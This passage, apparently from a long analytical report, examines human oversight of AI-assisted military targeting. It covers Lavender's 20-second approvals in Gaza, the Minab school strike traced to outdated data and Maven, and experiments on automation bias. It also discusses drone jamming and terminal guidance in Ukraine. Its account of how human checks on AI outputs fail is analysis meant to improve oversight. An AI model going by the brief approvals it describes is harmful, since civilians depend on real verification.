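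Both sides accept that officers use software to help find targets and that people approve those targets. The figures of 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds rest on anonymous sources. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is serious evidence, but they may not have known how other units worked, and the 20 seconds are one officer's account of a personal habit. The directives are evidence of the rules analysts had to follow, but the dispute is about whether they followed them. Both accounts could be true if the rules required an independent examination and busy officers skipped it. Records of how long officers kept each file open and how many proposals they rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

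### What a check on sex can find

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have reduced Lavender's mistakes, because it could not distinguish a wrongly marked man from an actual militant. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, five of whom are women (an invented figure). An officer who checks only that each target is male removes the five women. That leaves 95 mistakes among 995 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9.5%.

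A longer check might have brought the error rate below 10%. The army could reply that analysts working without Lavender might also be wrong in 10% of cases. That may be true, and it would be a reason to use the software, but it would not justify so short a check.

Urgency doesn't explain the 20 seconds very well either. Membership in an armed group seldom changes within a day, so an analyst could examine the evidence for it well before Where's Daddy? sends an alert. The analyst has to wait for the alert to check whether the man is really at home and who is with him. Real-time control is supposed to establish both facts, and an analyst can't learn either by checking the target's sex.

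### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

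The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Air Force Times noted that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

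In March, people the military had briefed on its preliminary findings told The New York Times that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated DIA data that still coded the building as a military target. Sources confirmed to The Washington Post that the building was on an American target list, but one said it was listed as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the area.

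Real-time control had little chance of saving the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the attack between the first missile and those that followed. A father waiting at the entrance told the Washington Post that two more blasts came five or ten seconds after the first one he heard. If he is right, nobody had time to look at the damage and stop the later missiles. There may have been time if another missile had hit the school before the blasts he heard, as Just Security's account suggests. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. But an observer who believed the building was naval would have taken the rising smoke as a sign of success.

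### Old data, skipped checks and the part Maven played

The evidence for bad data is strong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019, almost seven years before the strike, and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, and the correction never reached the people who needed it. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

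The review also failed several times, as analysts looked at the building without updating the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the Pentagon kept revalidating a school as a military target (Kaine, 2026). American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind an entry. It remains unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

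In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and this contributed directly to the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (The New Arab, 2026) reported that the warnings were part of the platform analysts use to develop targets. If these accounts are correct, this was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the software gave a valid warning and people overrode it.

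The evidence against Maven is weaker. According to EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Officials had earlier told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and a former senior official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

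These accounts are compatible. The database could have supplied the wrong label, Maven could have carried it into a ranked list, and officers could have trusted the list. None of the accounts suggests that the software itself classified a school as a base. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures in which Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, but those figures are old for software that changes quickly, and they don't help explain a label that people had entered years earlier.

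Reports also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and used in the American version of Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. On either account, the outdated entry would have made Claude's output wrong, just as it misled the people involved.

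The same thing has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

Maven may still have contributed indirectly. According to Bloomberg's sources, it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Staff will make fewer mistakes if they use the time saved to check the entries, but may make more if they use it to attack more places. The Pentagon's inquiry should be able to establish which happened at Central Command, but by late October the Pentagon had neither published it nor set a date for publication.

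Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the UN mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not sufficiently verify it. If so, someone had a recent reason to attack that building, and the outdated label in the database explains only why nobody objected.

### Negligence or recklessness

The UN mission found that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and recklessly went ahead. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the Americans therefore acted "wilfully", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

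Just Security's analysis, which relied on the early reports of a database error, is more cautious about criminal liability. It holds that prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error in which nobody knew the building was a school falls well short of this. The statute also makes commanders liable for consciously disregarding clear information about a violation, but Just Security thought this unlikely to apply unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. CNN's later reporting brings the case closer to the standard, because the commanders reportedly knew that the data were old, but nobody has reported that they knew about the school.

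The failure to take adequate precautions is much less in doubt. Just Security considers the failure to verify the target a separate breach, because the target was a fixed building that anyone could inspect in commercial satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### When a brief approval is enough

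An army can defend short approvals by pointing to the work that came before them. If an analyst spent a day examining a building last week, a general who spends two minutes reviewing the conclusion does not need to repeat the analysis, just as the fighter pilot in Ekelhof's example did not need to repeat the targeting cell's work. The law applies to what the attackers did as a whole, so a short final approval is not by itself a breach. The process the Israeli military describes, in which an analyst independently examines each target, would support this defence if officers followed it.

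The defence fails if nobody examined the particular target beforehand. According to the anonymous officers, Lavender's mark replaced that examination in the early weeks. An officer who knows that the software is right nine times out of ten still does not know whether it is right about a particular man.

Minab is a different case because several people did review the site, but their reviews lacked independent information. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching an error and use separate evidence, the error gets past all five about 3% of the time. If all five read the same outdated entry, the error gets past them every time, so five approvals may amount to only one check, or none. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers, since a legal review that starts from the DIA's classification cannot reveal that the classification is wrong.

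A brief approval can still be useful if the approver asks about the earlier checks. In one minute, a commander can read the date of the newest image, see who last examined the site and look for unresolved warnings, but can't find out what a building is. At Minab, according to The Decoder, the imagery was seven years old. A simple rule against approving any fixed target without a recent image would have sent this one back to the analysts.

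### How many targets one person can verify

The time a real check takes varies a lot, but a rough estimate shows the scale. In this invented example, a reviewer needs 1 minute to open a recent image of a building, 3 to compare it with older ones, 5 to search maps, websites and business listings, 10 to read the intelligence behind the entry, 4 to study the surroundings and 2 to write down the result. The total is 25 minutes. The table shows what fits into an eight-hour day without breaks.

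| Targets per reviewer per day | Time for each | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 minutes | All of the checks |
| 100 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | Compare new and old images |
| 480 | 1 minute | Open one recent image |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds | Confirm one simple fact |

Either comparing images, which takes four minutes in this example, or doing a five-minute search would probably have exposed the error at Minab. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

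American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association, or about 340 a day. At 25 minutes each, checking them all would take about 5,400 hours, which 18 people could do in the 38 days. The opening phase would have required 24 reviewers, because Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, about 460 a day. Real reviews need more people, because some cases are hard and staff need rest. But even if each target took ten times as long, 180 reviewers could have handled the average load. The DIA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at the combatant commands, according to The New York Times.

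These analysts have other work, and one person familiar with the process told the *Washington Post* that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. That makes the failure easier to understand, but a state that plans to strike hundreds of targets a day can foresee that it will need people to check them. The United States also helped choose the day the war began. It could have checked the oldest entries first, or left doubtful buildings for later in the week. A building that has stood in the same place for decades leaves time for this, unlike a missile launcher that is about to move.

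People are harder to verify than buildings, because membership in an armed group doesn't show up in a satellite image. Checking Lavender's 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 working days for one officer. At 25 minutes each, it would take about 15,400 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in 39 days. If reading the intelligence on one person properly takes two hours, the same 50 analysts would need half a year. That is a heavy burden for an army at war, but the army had to examine only the people it was about to bomb. If it could check only 200 people a day, it could have limited its attacks to those 200.

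## Experiments in which people check a machine's judgement of a target

The armies that used targeting software in Gaza and Iran have not published how many of its mistakes their officers caught. Experimenters can measure how often people catch mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

That count is the usual measure of automation bias, but someone who rejected everything the machine proposed would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must also count how often people leave correct output alone. Psychologists call the opposite failing, rejecting a machine's good advice, *algorithm aversion*.

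### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a decision to strike. In it, 135 students each flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, the student saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the student answered again, and then the student either fired a missile or withdrew. Beforehand, the researchers showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

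The robot could not process the photographs, and it disagreed with the student half of the time, whether or not the student was right. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The researchers repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults, who did so in 67.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Almost nobody changed an answer after the robot agreed, so the loss of accuracy across all missions was about half as large.

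The participants had full authority over the missile, and the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

However, the participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The symbol had disappeared, so they could not check it again. Nobody told them how well they were doing, and their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55%. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and it can be reasonable to defer to a partner who seems more capable. Participants also used some judgement, since those who had been wrong at first were more likely to switch.

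The only clue that the robot was guessing was how often it disagreed with the student. A student who is right 72% of the time should disagree with a perfect partner on only 28% of missions, or three or four out of 12, but the robot disagreed on six. Hardly anyone could notice this during 12 missions without knowing their own score, but an army can compare thousands of judgements by its analysts and its software. It could tell from an unusually high rate of disagreement that the analysts or the software had gone wrong, even before it knew which judgements were correct.

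Participants changed their minds less readily when they had judged that a building held civilians than when they had judged that it held enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for bad advice to persuade people to hold fire than to shoot.

### Identifying aircraft: the public and West Point cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After their first answer, most received a recommendation that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. Participants could then change their answer.

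People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% probability of switching after AI advice. The probability rose to 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. On this evidence, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more trusting than no introduction.

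But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how well they used it. Accuracy is a more useful measure. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that led to the correct answer rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Until recently, little direct evidence existed about soldiers. In May 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to settle the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance that it would change a participant's answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

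This result gives some support to relying on trained officers, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and AI background. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps explain the difference, but they did not test that. People were not randomly assigned to the academy, and the two surveys were three years apart.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as one would expect if the count included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Cadets in those rounds would be counted as rejecting correct advice when they kept an answer that agreed with it.

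### Whether expertise protects people

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

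These were specialists doing a version of their normal job. They had also seen the system succeed before it failed, like an officer who has approved a long run of sound targets. The problem persists with newer software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a state-of-the-art language model for diagnosis.

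Advice can also influence judgements that have no agreed answer, which matters for proportionality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

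No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a commander who accepts a machine's view of what is proportionate and later endorses the opposite view has not given the independent human judgement that the ICRC wants.

### When the person makes the result worse

All of these experiments compare people's performance with their own unaided performance or with that of other people. An army choosing a procedure must also ask how well the machine would perform alone.

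*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

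The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
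| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision. When judging hotel reviews, people must therefore have changed more of the AI's correct answers than of its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to reject advice about it.

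Better models have not reversed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and most of the tasks did not involve war.

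Machines already outperform officers at some military tasks. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH 3, an American exercise, human operators took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and that the winning company had carefully prepared its data. The exercise tested planning, not the checking of targets. It also did not show whether officers reviewing the tool's plans would have removed the unviable 3% or spoiled some of the viable 97%.

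The attentive supervisor in the invented calculation near the beginning shows why a better machine can make this problem worse. That supervisor stops 24% of attacks on wrong targets and mistakenly stops 2% of correct attacks. Applied to machines of different accuracy, the same rates give these results for every 1,000 attacks:

| Attacks on wrong targets | Wrong attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped |
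|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | 16 |
| 50 | 12 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 20 |

As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to catch. The supervisor also mistakenly stops slightly more correct attacks, because there are more of them, and may become less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

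The supervisor in the last row may still be worth keeping. Where the army can repeat a stopped attack, twenty delays may be acceptable in exchange for preventing two or three strikes that could each kill a family.

The danger to civilians is much greater when a person can not only stop strikes but also order them on objects that the machine judged not to be targets. Suppose a machine examines 900 civilian objects and wrongly marks 9 of them as military. With no supervisor, all 9 would be attacked. If a supervisor can only stop strikes and catches 3 of the errors, 6 are attacked. If the supervisor can also order strikes, and does so by mistake for 1% of the 891 objects that the machine marked as civilian, about 9 more are attacked, for a total of about 15.

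An army with an accurate machine could therefore let one officer stop a strike but require a second, independent source before anyone attacks something the machine marked as civilian. That would keep most of the protection and limit harmful overrides, but it would also let some real targets escape, for example if the enemy disguised its launchers as civilian trucks.

These results support Ney's point that human control has no value in itself. But they average over ordinary errors, and a person may still be the only safeguard against a rare, obvious mistake that kills a hundred people. The comparison also depends on knowing the machine's accuracy in that particular war, which an enemy will try to change.

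### What helped people check, and what did not

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), researchers have tried to reduce overreliance in two broad ways: making people consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand how reliable the AI is. The first has worked better in these experiments, though far from perfectly.

The simplest version has people judge before they see the machine's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony. In the third case, the supposed AI contradicted the testimony. This wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly those who saw it before judging for themselves. Agudo and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their later judgement towards it. They also describe a nutrition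 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong advice, though some still did.

Holbrook's participants and the cadets both made their own judgement before receiving the machine's, but most of Holbrook's participants still gave way to the machine, while the cadets seldom did. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One plausible reason is that the cadets had visible features to rely on, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. If so, a first judgement helps most when people have solid evidence for it. Similarly, a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

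This would be easy to arrange for fixed targets. An analyst could look at a recent unlabelled image, write down what the building appears to be, and only then open the database entry. At Minab, the analyst would have seen a sports field and brightly painted walls before reading the entry that listed the site as military.

Warnings only partly protected people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes than people told it was right 80% of the time. In another of their experiments, a general warning about AI errors also gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked without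 it.

Vicente and Matute also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they had stopped using it. An officer who has worked with the same software for months may therefore not be an independent check on it, even when judging a target without its help.

More specific training might work better, because a warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell an operator which mistakes to look for. The Patriot crews, for example, could have practised on flight paths that their software mistook for missiles. None of these experiments directly tested such training. The cadets did pay attention to evidence of reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. This information barely affected how often the comparable members of the public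 changed theirs.

Training operators on a machine's errors can also make them trust it too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was significantly better than humans. Operators need to know how often the machine is right as well as how it fails.

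Explanations have a mixed record. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The 2026 analysis, however, found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. These findings can all be true. If a machine is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their average score, but it will also let more of the machine's errors through, which increases the risk to families living in buildings it has mislabelled.

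People also reversed their judgements almost as often when the machine seemed less human. They did so in 67.9% of cases with a talking humanoid, and in 65.1% when Holbrook and colleagues replaced it with a plain device that showed its judgement in a text box.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of giving each person fewer cases. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, comes fairly close to testing it. Automatic cues gave no benefit when people were alert, and tired people became more confident in their false alarms. This suggests that long shifts are risky, but it doesn't show how many targets an officer can check well in a day. Volume alone can make checking impossible, though. According to the U.S. Air Force, two AI tools in an earlier DASH exercise each produced more than 6,000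 options for about 20 problems in one hour. At more than 100 options a minute from each tool, officers could examine only a small selection.

Another possibility is to give the person different work from the machine's. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in 2026 when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a correlation across experiments, and other differences between the experiments may explain it. In targeting, software could compare thousands of images for changes while an analyst finds out who uses a building, which is information the software doesn't have.

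### What carries over to combat

The percentages should not be applied to war. Most participants were civilians, nobody's life depended on their answers, and even the cadets were looking at pictures for bonus course credit. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with experienced personnel. Soldiers may take more care when the deaths would be real, but they may also be tired, frightened or under orders to hurry.

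The rate of bad advice is an even bigger difference. Holbrook's robot was useless, and Horowitz and Kahn made about half of their recommendations wrong. Officers would probably stop trusting a system that failed that often. Bad advice from a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases would do less damage overall, but people would have less reason to look for it. Even Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions in almost a third of the later cases, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people watch for rare errors.

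Other features of the experiments are quite realistic. Holbrook's participants never found out whether they had been right, and officers often don't either, especially if their army assumes that the people it killed were combatants. Professionals also accept machines' judgements outside the laboratory. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, although only about two in ten of those it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

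An army's orders can have the same effect as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedure requires staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results will be bad even if no individual is biased. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had sweeping approval to use its lists, so better psychological training might have changed little.

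An army can measure how well its own officers check targets by planting false ones in exercises run at the pace it expects in war, then counting how many the officers catch and how many correct targets they reject. Waiting for enough real errors would take too long. If a system is wrong about 10 of 1,000 targets and officers catch 3, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. If the army plants 200 errors and they catch 60, the range narrows to roughly 24% to 37%. The army should spread the planted errors thinly over many exercises, because officers who expect a false target every few minutes will look harder than they would in a real campaign.

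## Drones in Ukraine: jammed links, machine guidance and deliberate attacks on civilians

Unlike the people in those experiments, drone pilots in Ukraine cannot always act on their judgement. Both armies jam each other's radios, so a pilot may see that a strike is going wrong but be unable to send the drone a command.

Many of the attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft with a camera. A pilot wearing video goggles flies the drone into the target. The pilot's commands and the drone's video both travel by radio.

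### Why the link fails close to the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses to receive its pilot's commands. Whether the noise drowns out the commands depends largely on distance, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a pilot flies a drone straight towards a truck 10 kilometres away, which carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 500 metres from the truck, it is 9.5 kilometres from the pilot, or 19 times as far. The noise then reaches the drone 19², or 361, times as strong as the commands. Even if the jammer had a hundredth of the transmitter's power, its noise would be more than three times as strong as the commands.

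Real links resist jamming better than this because they can hop between frequencies and use antennas that favour signals from the pilot's direction. But they still tend to fail in the last stretch of the flight, when a supervisor is most likely to need them.

The pilot may still receive video after the drone stops receiving commands. The video receiver is beside the pilot, so the jammer on the truck is 10 kilometres away from it and has no distance advantage over the drone. The pilot could then watch a cyclist ride into view and be unable to do anything about it. A link can also fail without jamming, when the drone drops behind trees or houses that block the signal.

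### Machine guidance and the fibre-optic cable

One remedy is to let software fly the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen. The software stores the marked patch of the image, searches each new video frame for the closest match, and steers to keep that match in the centre. This needs no radio, so a jammer can't interrupt it.

The software follows the target's appearance, however, and basic versions have no information about what the target is or whose it is. If the truck drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out on the other side, the drone may follow the wrong truck. If smoke hides the truck, the drone may continue to its last known position, fix on something else or dive into the ground, depending on its programming. According to the ICRC, an attacker using precision-guided munitions has to understand how the guidance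 works and how smoke or false satellite signals would affect it in order to assess whether an attack is lawful. Likewise, a pilot who doesn't know what the drone does when it loses its target can't make that assessment.

The other remedy is to replace the radio link with a very thin glass fibre, which the drone unwinds from a spool as it flies. Commands and video pass along the fibre as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them, and the picture stays clear behind a hill or between houses. Unless the fibre breaks, the pilot can see the target and steer the drone until impact.

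### Twenty seconds beyond recall

Suppose a pilot marks a truck when the drone is 500 metres away from it, and the link then fails. At 25 metres a second, the drone hits the truck 20 seconds later, and nobody can stop it in that time.

In 20 seconds, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 28 metres, a cyclist at 15 kilometres per hour about 83, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour about 278. So the pilot needs some confidence both that nobody is beside the truck and that no car within nearly 300 metres is about to pull up there. A camera pointed at the truck may not show that much road.

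If the truck is in a field on an open front, with no traffic on the tracks around it, a judgement made at lock-on will nearly always still hold at impact. In a town, someone can walk out of a shop or a minibus can stop nearby before the drone hits. A simple model illustrates the difference. Assume nobody is near the truck at first and civilians come close enough to be hurt at random moments, on average once every *T* seconds. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* seconds is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). The values of *T* in the table are invented.

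| Place | Average gap between arrivals | Lock-on at 500 m (20 seconds) | Lock-on at 200 m (8 seconds) | Cable (last 3 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field at the front | 1 day | 0.02% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Side street | 5 minutes | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Shopping street | 30 seconds | 49% | 23% | 10% |

The last column assumes that a pilot connected to the drone by cable needs three seconds to notice someone, decide and turn the drone away, so only people who arrive less than three seconds before impact cannot be saved. This somewhat overstates the cable's benefit, because it assumes that the pilot notices everyone. The crew member guiding the bomb at Grdelica also had live video, but did not notice a train until it was too late.

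Locking on later is a precaution that needs no new equipment, and in this model it more than halves the risk in the town. It is practicable only if jamming doesn't cut the link first. If the link fails 400 metres from the target, a pilot who waits until 200 metres to lock on will lose the drone.

Twenty seconds can matter on an open front too if the target is a person, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded in that time. The ICRC points out that a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. A separate rule forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer defend themselves, but a pilot who has lost the link can't respond if the soldier surrenders.

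### Whether the cable makes control feasible

An army could argue that nobody can recall a jammed drone, so control over its last 20 seconds was not feasible. This argument is weak if the unit also had a cable-guided drone ready to fly, at least on the ICRC's view that feasible precautions include those another available weapon would have allowed.

The cable has military disadvantages, which a commander may take into account. A spool with ten kilometres of fibre weighs a kilogram or more, so a drone that can lift three kilograms can carry at most two kilograms of explosives. The extra weight also makes the drone slower and clumsier, and it can't fly further than the length of its fibre. The pilot has to avoid tight turns, and the fibre can break or snag on branches and power lines. Enemy soldiers who find it on the ground may be able to trace it back to the pilot. The spool also makes the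 drone more expensive.

But the cable has some military advantages. An enemy can't jam it, so more drones should reach their targets, and it gives off no radio signal to reveal where the pilot is. An army that already uses cable-guided drones because they hit more often would have trouble arguing that using them to protect civilians is impracticable.

A shortage of cabled drones is a better defence. Suppose only two of a unit's ten drones have cables. Based on the figures in the table, using a cable instead of a lock-on at 500 metres lowers the chance of hitting a newcomer by about 39 percentage points in the shopping street, 5 in the side street and 0.02 in the field. But a commander who uses both cabled drones against trucks in open fields, and then attacks in the town with radio-controlled drones, has used the available means of control where they protected almost nobody.

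Once both cable drones are gone, controlling the last stretch of the next attack is infeasible. The commander can still wait for the truck to leave town, have the pilot lock on closer to the target, or call off the attack. In the shopping street, a 49% chance of hitting a passer-by may make the attack disproportionate whichever drone is used.

Whether the attack with the jammed drone breached Article 57 depends on what else the unit could have used and how busy the street was. Locking on is not a breach by itself, any more than firing an artillery shell is.

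### Locking on to a target and searching for one

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon covers a drone that searches an area for anything matching the profile of a truck and strikes one that nobody has looked at. It does not cover a drone that locks on to a truck its pilot has chosen, because the definition excludes autonomy in navigation and in locking on to a pre-defined target.

Searching also takes longer. If a drone spends ten minutes looking for a match, the chance that a civilian passes any given spot in the quiet side street rises from 6% to 86%. The person who launched the drone may never have seen the street.

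The risk also depends heavily on the target profile. The ICRC classes tanks and armoured personnel carriers as military by nature, so an object that matches such a profile will probably still be a lawful target at impact. But in the ICRC's view, sending an autonomous weapon after troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger it. Both armies in Ukraine also move men and supplies in ordinary vans and pick-ups, and a profile broad enough to include those would also fit many civilian cars.

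Outsiders have trouble establishing whether a person or the drone itself chose the target of a particular strike. Both kinds of drone need a camera, a small computer and software that analyses images, and their strikes can look the same on video. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The Ukrainian drone maker Saker said in 2023 that its drone had attacked without a human operator on a small scale. The agency was describing an enemy's weapon and the company its own product, so both had reasons to exaggerate, and neither identified a strike that others could check. A computer from a wreck may show that a drone could recognise vehicles, but showing that nobody chose the target would take the drone's log or testimony from the unit that launched it.

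### What the pilots saw in Kherson

In the southern region of Kherson, investigators have far better evidence of who chose the targets. Ukrainian forces retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, and the Russian army withdrew across the Dnipro River. The UN Human Rights Council had set up the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine earlier that year to investigate violations in the war. The Commission's report *They are hunting us* (2025) found that Russian drone pilots on the far bank had systematically attacked civilians on the Ukrainian side since July 2024.

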